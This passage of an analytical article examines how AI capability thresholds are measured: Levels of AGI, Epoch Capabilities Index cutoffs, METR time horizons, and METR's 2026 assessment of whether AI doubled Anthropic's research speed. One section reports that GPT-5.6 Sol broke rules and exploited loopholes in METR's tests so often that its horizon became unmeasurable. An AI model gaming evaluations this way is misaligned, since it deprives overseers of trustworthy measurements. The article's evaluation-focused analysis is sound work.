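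Astra's level is less clear under *Levels of AGI*. Its 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath suggests Virtuoso performance or better in mathematics, but a general rating at that level requires the same standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to learning new skills, and Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on it, depending on the harness. No published test compares Astra with skilled adults across most kinds of mental work. A cautious assessor could reasonably rate Astra Competent, the second level, while a more generous one could argue for Expert.

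So Astra is at level 4 on OpenAI's scale and perhaps 2 or 3 on the *Levels of AGI* scale. Assessors could agree on everything Astra can do and still assign these different levels, because OpenAI's wording allows success in a single field to count, while *Levels of AGI* requires breadth. *Levels of AGI* could remove much of the remaining doubt by listing the tasks and replacing "most" with a percentage, although both the list and the percentage would have to be chosen by convention.

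### Why a conventional line can still be clear

Some decisions about a model are yes or no, such as whether a developer releases it or a regulator requires an outside evaluation. These decisions need a cutoff, even though capability rises gradually and any line between these levels can be criticized as arbitrary. A model at 161.9, for example, is hardly different from one at 162.1. Duties such as spending on security could rise gradually with a score, but somebody would still have to decide where they start.

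The legal age of adulthood is somewhat arbitrary, since people don't mature overnight on their eighteenth birthday, but it is easy to apply. Courts rarely argue about who is an adult because they can check a birth certificate. An ECI line could be nearly as clear if the rule specified a frozen version of the index and how to treat uncertainty.

The treatment of uncertainty makes a real difference. Epoch AI's later table gives a 90% interval for each model, and three simple rules applied to a line at 162 have different results:

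| The line counts as crossed when | First model to cross it | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| The top of the interval reaches 162 | GPT-5.5 Pro (top at 164.88) | 23 April 2026 |
| The best estimate reaches 162 | Claude Fable 5 (162.48) | 9 June 2026 |
| The bottom of the interval reaches 162 | None of the record-setting models listed (highest bottom at 159.33) | – |

A regulator who worries most about missing a dangerous model would choose the top of the interval, while one who worries more about imposing needless duties would choose the bottom. Two assessors who know which rule applies would agree about both models, even if they disagreed about whether the rule was good.

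A sharp cutoff between levels also gives developers a reason to stay just below it, which they could do by leaving out their best results. If a higher score helped them commercially, they could instead train for the tests. Epoch AI limits selective reporting by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards, but it accepts that training for benchmarks can inflate some scores.

The bigger weakness is that a clear line may not mark anything worth regulating. Epoch AI says absolute ECI values are meaningless on their own, and there is no agreed ability that models gain at 162. Anyone who proposes 162 as a legal threshold has to connect it to something outside the index, such as the length of the tasks that models can complete. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures that length.

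## Measuring a level by the length of task a model can complete

Unlike an ECI score, a time horizon refers to work that people do. If a model has a 50% time horizon of eight hours, it should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The number measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

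METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and has since revised its tasks and calculations.

### From timed people to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method that starts by timing people on tasks. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, rather than the ordinary average of five. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

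Each task has to be a single piece of work that a program can score. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. A more typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

METR then chooses a harness for the model, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Each run has token and time limits. Reviewers check for runs where the model cheated and for signs that it needed a higher token limit.

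The last step is to fit a logistic curve, the same S-shape that the ECI uses, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. METR's formula can be written in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1, a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

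Two published figures are therefore enough to recover the whole curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5's results on the original tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure is 10.7 times the 80% figure, or 3.4 doublings. The odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over that range, so β is about 0.585, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds by a third. The other rows of the table follow from that slope.

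| Chance of success | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 30% | 20 hours |
| 20% | 52 hours |

The seven-second figure is almost certainly wrong. METR (2025) reported that models older than Opus 4.5 already succeeded almost 100% of the time on very short tasks. The curve has to fit tasks of every length with a single slope, so it can be far off at its ends. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 80% horizon is also vulnerable to a poor fit, though less so, because it comes from the same two parameters as the 50% horizon.

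A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance at every task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the tasks where its results were mixed.

### How far the number moves

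Until 3 March 2026, METR's program included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR (2026) explains that this tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Most of the tasks are short for a strong model, so a shallower curve that still fits its successes on them reaches 50% at a longer task length. For example, if Opus 4.5's 80% horizon stayed at 27 minutes but β fell from 0.585 to 0.55, its 50% horizon would rise from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

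A shortage of long tasks causes more uncertainty than the penalty did. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6 still ran from 5 to 66 hours. An assessor could not tell from those results whether the model had reached eight hours, or even 40.

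When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it had few left.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about language models, objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was a problem only because METR had chosen such a low success rate. He pointed out that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He is right that a level set at 80% would stay measurable for longer, since Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only about four hours. It would also be closer to what an employer means by being able to do a job. But the shortage of long tasks would still affect the 80% figure, because those tasks help determine the slope.

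Cheating can affect the measured time horizon more than any of this. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes METR's attempt to test GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had evaluated. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those runs as failures, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding the runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

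If two assessors followed the same rule for scoring cheating, they would report the same number but still wouldn't know what Sol can do. A run in which the model uses a loophole doesn't show whether it could have done the work honestly. Counting the run as a failure probably understates the model's ability, and counting it as a success probably overstates it. To get better evidence, assessors would need to close the loophole and run the task again.

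The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, reanalyses METR's data. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may come from only a few attempts. Including that uncertainty widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some professionals fail are harder than one would judge from the successful times alone. If METR's times were all too long or too short by as much as individuals' times typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

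The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the growth rate stays the same. Such an error therefore matters much less to a forecaster studying the trend than to an assessor deciding whether one model has reached eight hours. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the error vary with task length and could change the doubling time.

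### The update of November 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. They also say in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They provide robustness checks and appendices on how they estimated difficulty, diagnostics for the time horizon, and the modelling behind an index called MCI.

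According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding.

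Longer tasks should raise the 16-hour ceiling, but it is harder to measure how long people take to complete them. If three people each spent a month of 160 working hours on one task, METR would pay for 480 hours of work to get a single task length. Estimating the lengths would cost much less, but it would bring back the risk that the estimates for all the long tasks are wrong in the same direction.

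In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. It's hard to tell how much this counts against the models without knowing how often the same judges would find people's designs useful. In another open-ended task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised by the results.

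A model that always fails a certain kind of task, even short ones, has no 50% horizon for it. If METR combined such tasks with others, the measured horizon would depend on the share of each. Suppose a fifth of the tasks at every length required judgement and Opus 4.5 failed them all, while its results on the rest followed the curve in the table. Its 50% horizon would then be about two hours instead of 4 hours 49 minutes. If more than half of the tasks at every length required judgement, it would have no 50% horizon.

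### Whether the tasks and the people are realistic

The writer Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program scores every task, so the work can't be very open-ended. The AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to use a scarce resource efficiently, and few have severe consequences for a mistake.

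METR accepts these limits and has produced some of the best evidence for them. In follow-up work, AI agents did substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. METR's *Notes* also summarise a study of recent agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified coding problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests.

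If maintainers rejected half of Opus 4.5's passing work at every task length, an 80% success rate would become 40%, and its 50% time horizon would shrink to almost nothing. This exaggerates the problem, because maintainers also reject human work and an agent could revise its solution after feedback. METR warns only against a naive reading of the scores. But the example shows that a level based on completing eight-hour tasks needs to define both "complete" and "eight hours".

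Witkin also objects that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR responds partly by describing the people it hires, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This addresses doubts about their skill, but not about whether they are typical. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis helps separate the effects of sample size and bias. Having few attempts per task does little harm, since random errors largely cancel out across more than a hundred tasks, but a bias shared by all the tasks would remain and could more than double or halve a horizon.

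METR thinks its times probably overstate how long professionals take in their everyday work, because the people it hires don't know the project. It compares them to new employees or freelance contractors. Someone who had worked on the same software for years might need much less than two hours for what METR calls a two-hour task.

Witkin's criticism works well against anyone who treats an eight-hour model as a replacement for an employee's working day, but less well against the measure itself. METR found that the time people need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, which would be surprising if the times were mostly noise.

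### Much shorter horizons inside AI companies

Data on real work inside AI companies offer a more direct test. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. By his estimate, the benchmark horizons are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He concludes that the well-known charts badly mislead people about AI's current abilities.

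OpenAI's own figures are consistent with his estimate for the company. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. As a rough check, if these results are placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, a curve of the kind METR uses gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Naam reached the same figure in a different way, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. For Google, he relies on a single chart from the Gemini Argon release, which covers only one period and so can't show a trend.

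The same curve gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours at a 50% success rate, compared with 16 minutes at 80%. The choice of success rate also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. In March, OpenAI's success rates were 23% and 13%, which imply horizons of about 51 minutes at 50% and 13 minutes at 80%. Between March and October, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. Naam emphasises slow growth at 80% from June to October. At 50%, the doubling time of about five months is not much longer than METR's figure of about four months.

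These horizons are rough estimates, since they all lie outside the range of the data and two points can't test the shape of a curve. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the model if researchers learned to give agents only suitable work, and it could fall while the model improved if they began delegating harder tasks.

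Naam's multiples of 33 and 41 need more caution than his estimates in minutes, because he compared real work with benchmark horizons he extrapolated from ECI scores rather than using METR's measurements. For OpenAI, multiplying 16 minutes by 33 gives 8.8 hours, about twice the four hours that Mythos Preview reached at 80%. Using four hours instead would make the gaps about 15 times for OpenAI and 27 times for Google. The gaps are probably larger than that, because the companies' latest models should do better than Mythos Preview did.

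Naam also acknowledges that some of the gap was expected. People who knew METR's work had estimated that an expert in a particular field might finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled professionals. If the full tenfold difference applied, the remaining gap would be a factor of about 1.5 to 4. Different standards of success could account for some of that, since a solution can pass an automatic test and still need a colleague to correct it.

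Success rates also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Differences in task length may explain part of this spread, but a single horizon for "research at OpenAI" would still combine very different jobs.

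Naam says the charts misrepresent the real world but may be "narrowly correct" about the benchmark. METR similarly says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's normal work. The benchmark and the company data can both be accurate, because they use different tasks, people and standards of success. The company data are the better guide to how much unsupervised work an AI can take over today, while METR's tasks are better for comparing models, since every model is given the same ones.

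### What "an eight-hour model" leaves open

Suppose a developer announces an eight-hour model, meaning that its 50% horizon on METR's tasks is eight hours. The table shows how several of the choices and errors above would change that number. The last column converts each change into months of progress, assuming that horizons double every four months.

| Change | New horizon | Equivalent progress |
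|---|---|---|
| Removing a penalty that had inflated the horizon by a quarter | 6.4 hours | 1.3 months |
| Taking account of people's failed attempts | 10.2 to 11.8 hours | 1.4 to 2.2 months |
| Correcting human times that were all wrong by the typical difference between people | 3.5 or 18.4 hours | 4.8 months |
| Requiring 80% success, with the same slope as Opus 4.5 | 45 minutes | 14 months |

The 80% horizon depends heavily on how steeply the model's odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If the odds halved with each doubling of task length, instead of falling by a third, the 80% horizon would be two hours rather than 45 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon of eight hours can therefore differ greatly in how reliable they are on shorter tasks.

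A developer could close most of these gaps by specifying the version of METR's tasks, the success rate, the harness, the token limit and the treatment of cheating. Two assessors with the same results should then agree on the best estimate, and a rule about the confidence interval would settle cases near the threshold. They could agree even if METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans were wrong, because the level would be defined by those figures rather than by the tasks' true length.

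The difficulty is greater if "an eight-hour model" means one that can do any intellectual work that takes a person eight hours. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model might complete eight-hour tasks in one field but only tasks of a few minutes in another. As with the "arbitrary" mathematical statements, an average across fields would depend on how they were weighted.

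## Deciding whether AI has doubled the speed of research at a company

Unlike a time horizon, which describes a single model, Anthropic's research-speed threshold describes how quickly a series of models improves. An assessor therefore needs scores for many models, an earlier period to compare them with, and an explanation of what caused any change. In 2026 Anthropic and METR each tried to apply the threshold to Anthropic's data.

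### The wording of the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". On its policy page, Anthropic acknowledges that readers could have taken this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers.

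If the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labor, as in the simple formula for AI research, doubling the staff's productivity makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. To double the rate of progress, the staff would have to become four times as productive.

Anthropic clarified the definition in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, and said that the change didn't significantly affect the policy's substance. The company may always have meant the threshold this way, but the clarified version requires a much larger effect than it would if the threshold were about productivity, as some readers may have thought.

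Anthropic had issued three more versions by July. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic RSP v3.3 Takes Effect May 26* reports that one of them changed safety thresholds in ways the public document didn't fully explain. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. By then the baseline had changed from the progress of AI in 2018–2024 to Anthropic's own rate of progress without significant help from AI.

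A company can still meet the threshold without doubling its pace of research if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The dispute in 2026 was about the doubling. According to Zinner, the doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, as opposed to extra staff or computing, and if continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

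The condition about causes may be redundant for one of Anthropic's two baselines, the rate of progress that the company would expect without significant AI contributions. If this means the rate it could achieve this year with the same staff and computing but no AI, any progress above that rate would be due to AI by definition. The condition matters only if the expected rate is a projection of earlier trends, which the company could also exceed by adding staff. The two interpretations give quite different results for the figures that METR later published.

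### The levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have capability levels for AI that speeds up AI research. The table paraphrases OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 beside Anthropic's current policy.

| Company | Level based on the speed of progress | Level based on what AI can do for or instead of staff |
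|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years of baseline progress in one year, observed or expected | A model could replace all research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost |
| OpenAI | Critical: a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this continues for several months | High: the benefit equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research scientist |
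| Google DeepMind | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically | AI could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost |

A company whose models improved 1.9 times as fast as before would be just below Anthropic's level and far below OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind gives no number for its level, so assessors could disagree about whether the company had reached it.

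OpenAI gives the most specific baseline. It uses the pace of progress in 2024 and gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement. It also requires the faster pace to last for months, so a forecast or one unusually good model isn't enough. The disadvantage is that this delays the verdict. After three months at five times the 2024 pace, a company would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate.

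### The risk reports of February and August

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the first, from February 2026, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed this argument and found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion.

One of the main problems was a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. The argument as a whole did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it.

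METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and there were no public reports of the model doing so. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

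By the second report, on 14 August, tests of individual models had become less useful. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on trends, which take time to appear. The report was also a month out of date when it came out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives its coverage date as 15 July and says such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier.

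Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast ("less than a factor of 2"). Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, though it believed its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going.

METR reviewed the same section with access to the unredacted report and calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97. Anthropic's statement was correct by a margin of 0.03, or about 11 days of baseline progress over a year. But a reader told only "less than a factor of 2" could easily have assumed 1.3 or 1.5. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration.

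The extra precision didn't settle whether the threshold had been crossed. METR called it plausible that this had happened by 15 July, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published this review on 5 November together with its much larger assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic. METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop further acceleration.

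Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the information it received from Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, internal surveys, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers whom it considered the company's best informed on the subject. Anthropic withheld some data it thought too sensitive.

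The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering other evidence, METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

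Anthropic's threshold of 2 lies inside both ranges, so the verdict depends on how much certainty an assessor requires. If the best estimate must reach 2, the index result falls just short. If a reasonable chance is enough, the company has crossed the threshold. An assessor who wants to be nearly certain would wait. Which standard applies is unclear from the phrase "observe or expect".

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose how much they depended on the redacted material. In the report's opening, published in German translation by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be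 ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but the redactions prevent outsiders from testing the main conclusion with the same evidence. ETV Bharat reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to models.

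People with full access didn't agree completely either. METR describes considerable uncertainty and disagreement within its team, although most people on the project came to believe that the speed of research had doubled. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

### Which years form the baseline

A multiple of 1.9 depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. METR's index result uses the trend before October 2025, while its overall judgement refers to March 2024 to October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes another comparison from the report, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. All three give a figure of about two.

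They may share a weakness, which is that the earlier growth rate they compare against is too low. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. Suppose a company's index score used to rise by one point a month and now rises by 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the company's normal rate is 1.2 points, the true acceleration is 1.9 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.6, rather than 1.9.

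Anthropic's policy is stricter than METR's comparison. The policy's second baseline is the company's fastest stretch of at least three model generations without significant AI contributions, rather than its average rate. Anthropic's progress had already sped up in 2025, an increase it attributes mostly to factors other than AI. If that faster stretch lasted for three generations, it may be the right baseline, and the current multiple would be well below 1.9. But Claude was already helping with research by then, so an assessor could argue that the stretch doesn't qualify. The policy doesn't define how much help is "significant", and the assessment could depend on that definition.

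The philosopher Toby Ord questioned the recent period instead. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. When Ord allowed for that jump, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls his objection the strongest she has seen.

The invented company gains 19 points over ten months, or 1.9 a month. If five of those points came from a single jump, the other 14 amount to 1.4 a month. A straight line fitted to all the scores would be steeper because of the jump, even though the jump might never happen again.

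METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. That weakens Ord's argument but doesn't fully answer it, because compute can grow at the old average rate and still reach the models in uneven steps. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* provides some further evidence. It reports that Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index, slightly above Claude Fable 5's 161, at half the price. Opus 5 was the first Opus model on the higher trend line that Mythos had started. If size alone had produced the jump, Opus 5, which Mowshowitz believes is smaller, shouldn't have matched it so soon. But Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 partly on the larger model's outputs, in which case Opus 5 would have benefited indirectly from the larger model's size.

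Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores are only the part of METR's analysis that Anthropic didn't redact, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders can't weigh that evidence against Ord's reading, so whether they accept Shlegeris's reply depends on how much they trust METR.

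METR also repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks and with some models left out. Almost every version gave a result of about two. These checks guard well against a fluke in the calculation, but they can't show whether the years before October 2025 were typical.

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less to the tests than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced after checking it with public data.

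### Which models count

The multiple also rises when the data include models that the public can't use. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because METR added scores from newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

METR calls these models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed Model 2 in its August risk report and described it as more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

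A measure of research speed should include unreleased models, because the company's research has produced them and the company may be using them to do more research. If it holds its best model back for six months, the public scores reflect research that is six months old. But if unreleased models are included, only the company and anyone it invites can calculate the current figure.

METR also lists an unreleased model from 2022. A strong early model would make the old trend look flatter and the recent acceleration look larger.

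| Source of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's calculation from the private August report, for mid-July | 1.97 |
| METR's index result with unreleased models, October | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, October | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Ord's reading of the index | About 1.4 |

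The July figure is higher than the October one, although METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased. The difference most likely comes from using different data or methods in the two calculations. A difference that large could move a company across the doubling threshold and back without any change in its research.

Every figure in the table except METR's overall judgement rests mainly on benchmarks, which favour tasks that are easy to check. Progress on less well-specified work might have sped up less, or more. Rodriguez relays METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores haven't risen much faster than before, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Anthropic's policy covers progress in AI capabilities generally, so an assessor who uses the index has to assume that it also tracks capabilities that the benchmarks don't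 cover.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. METR is very uncertain about this number, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

The public part of the argument works mainly by eliminating other causes of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. A wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts any of them could have sustained it for a year. The timing also fits AI being a cause, because the acceleration began in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

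If the pace is 1.9 times the baseline and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, then AI contributes 0.72 and other causes contribute 0.18. Without AI, the company would now progress at 1.18 times its old rate, so AI has made this year's progress 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6 times, as fast as it would otherwise be.

The company's pace is nearly double its historical rate, but less than double what it could achieve today without AI. If AI still accounted for 80% of the speedup, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to be double what the company could do without AI. Both comparisons are reasonable readings of progress "without significant AI contributions". METR's data suggest that the company falls just short of doubling on the first reading and well short on the second, unless the true acceleration is close to the top of its range.

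Anthropic's staff gave far higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated an average gain of about 12 times, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. News reports differ on whether they were estimating their speed or their productivity. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's.

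Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets an earlier claim of a fourfold gain as referring to labor acceleration, and judges a gain of that size very unlikely. A twelvefold gain would be even less likely. Under the square-root formula, it would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range.

METR (2026) found similar inflation in its May survey of AI users. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the change in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. People may finish tasks much sooner but choose less valuable ones, or spend the saved time checking what the AI wrote.

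Records of code don't rely on self-reports, but they have other problems. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under several standard economic models, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that a line of code is still as useful and concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, Anthropic now states in its policy that doubling researchers' output does not count as doubling the speed of research.

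Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of its AI research that Claude leads. That share was close to zero early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. If this saved the staff a quarter of their working time and had no other effect, they would work 1.33 times as fast, and progress would be about 1.15 times as fast. The research Claude leads therefore can't explain the acceleration by itself, which fits METR's finding that researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

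### The determination of 10 November

During METR's assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a company to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's filing.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had in the past failed to identify one until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
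| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress |

UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the second version, notes that Anthropic had not yet designated any current model as over the threshold. Anthropic removed that line on 10 November, but said that current models were not the basis for its determination.

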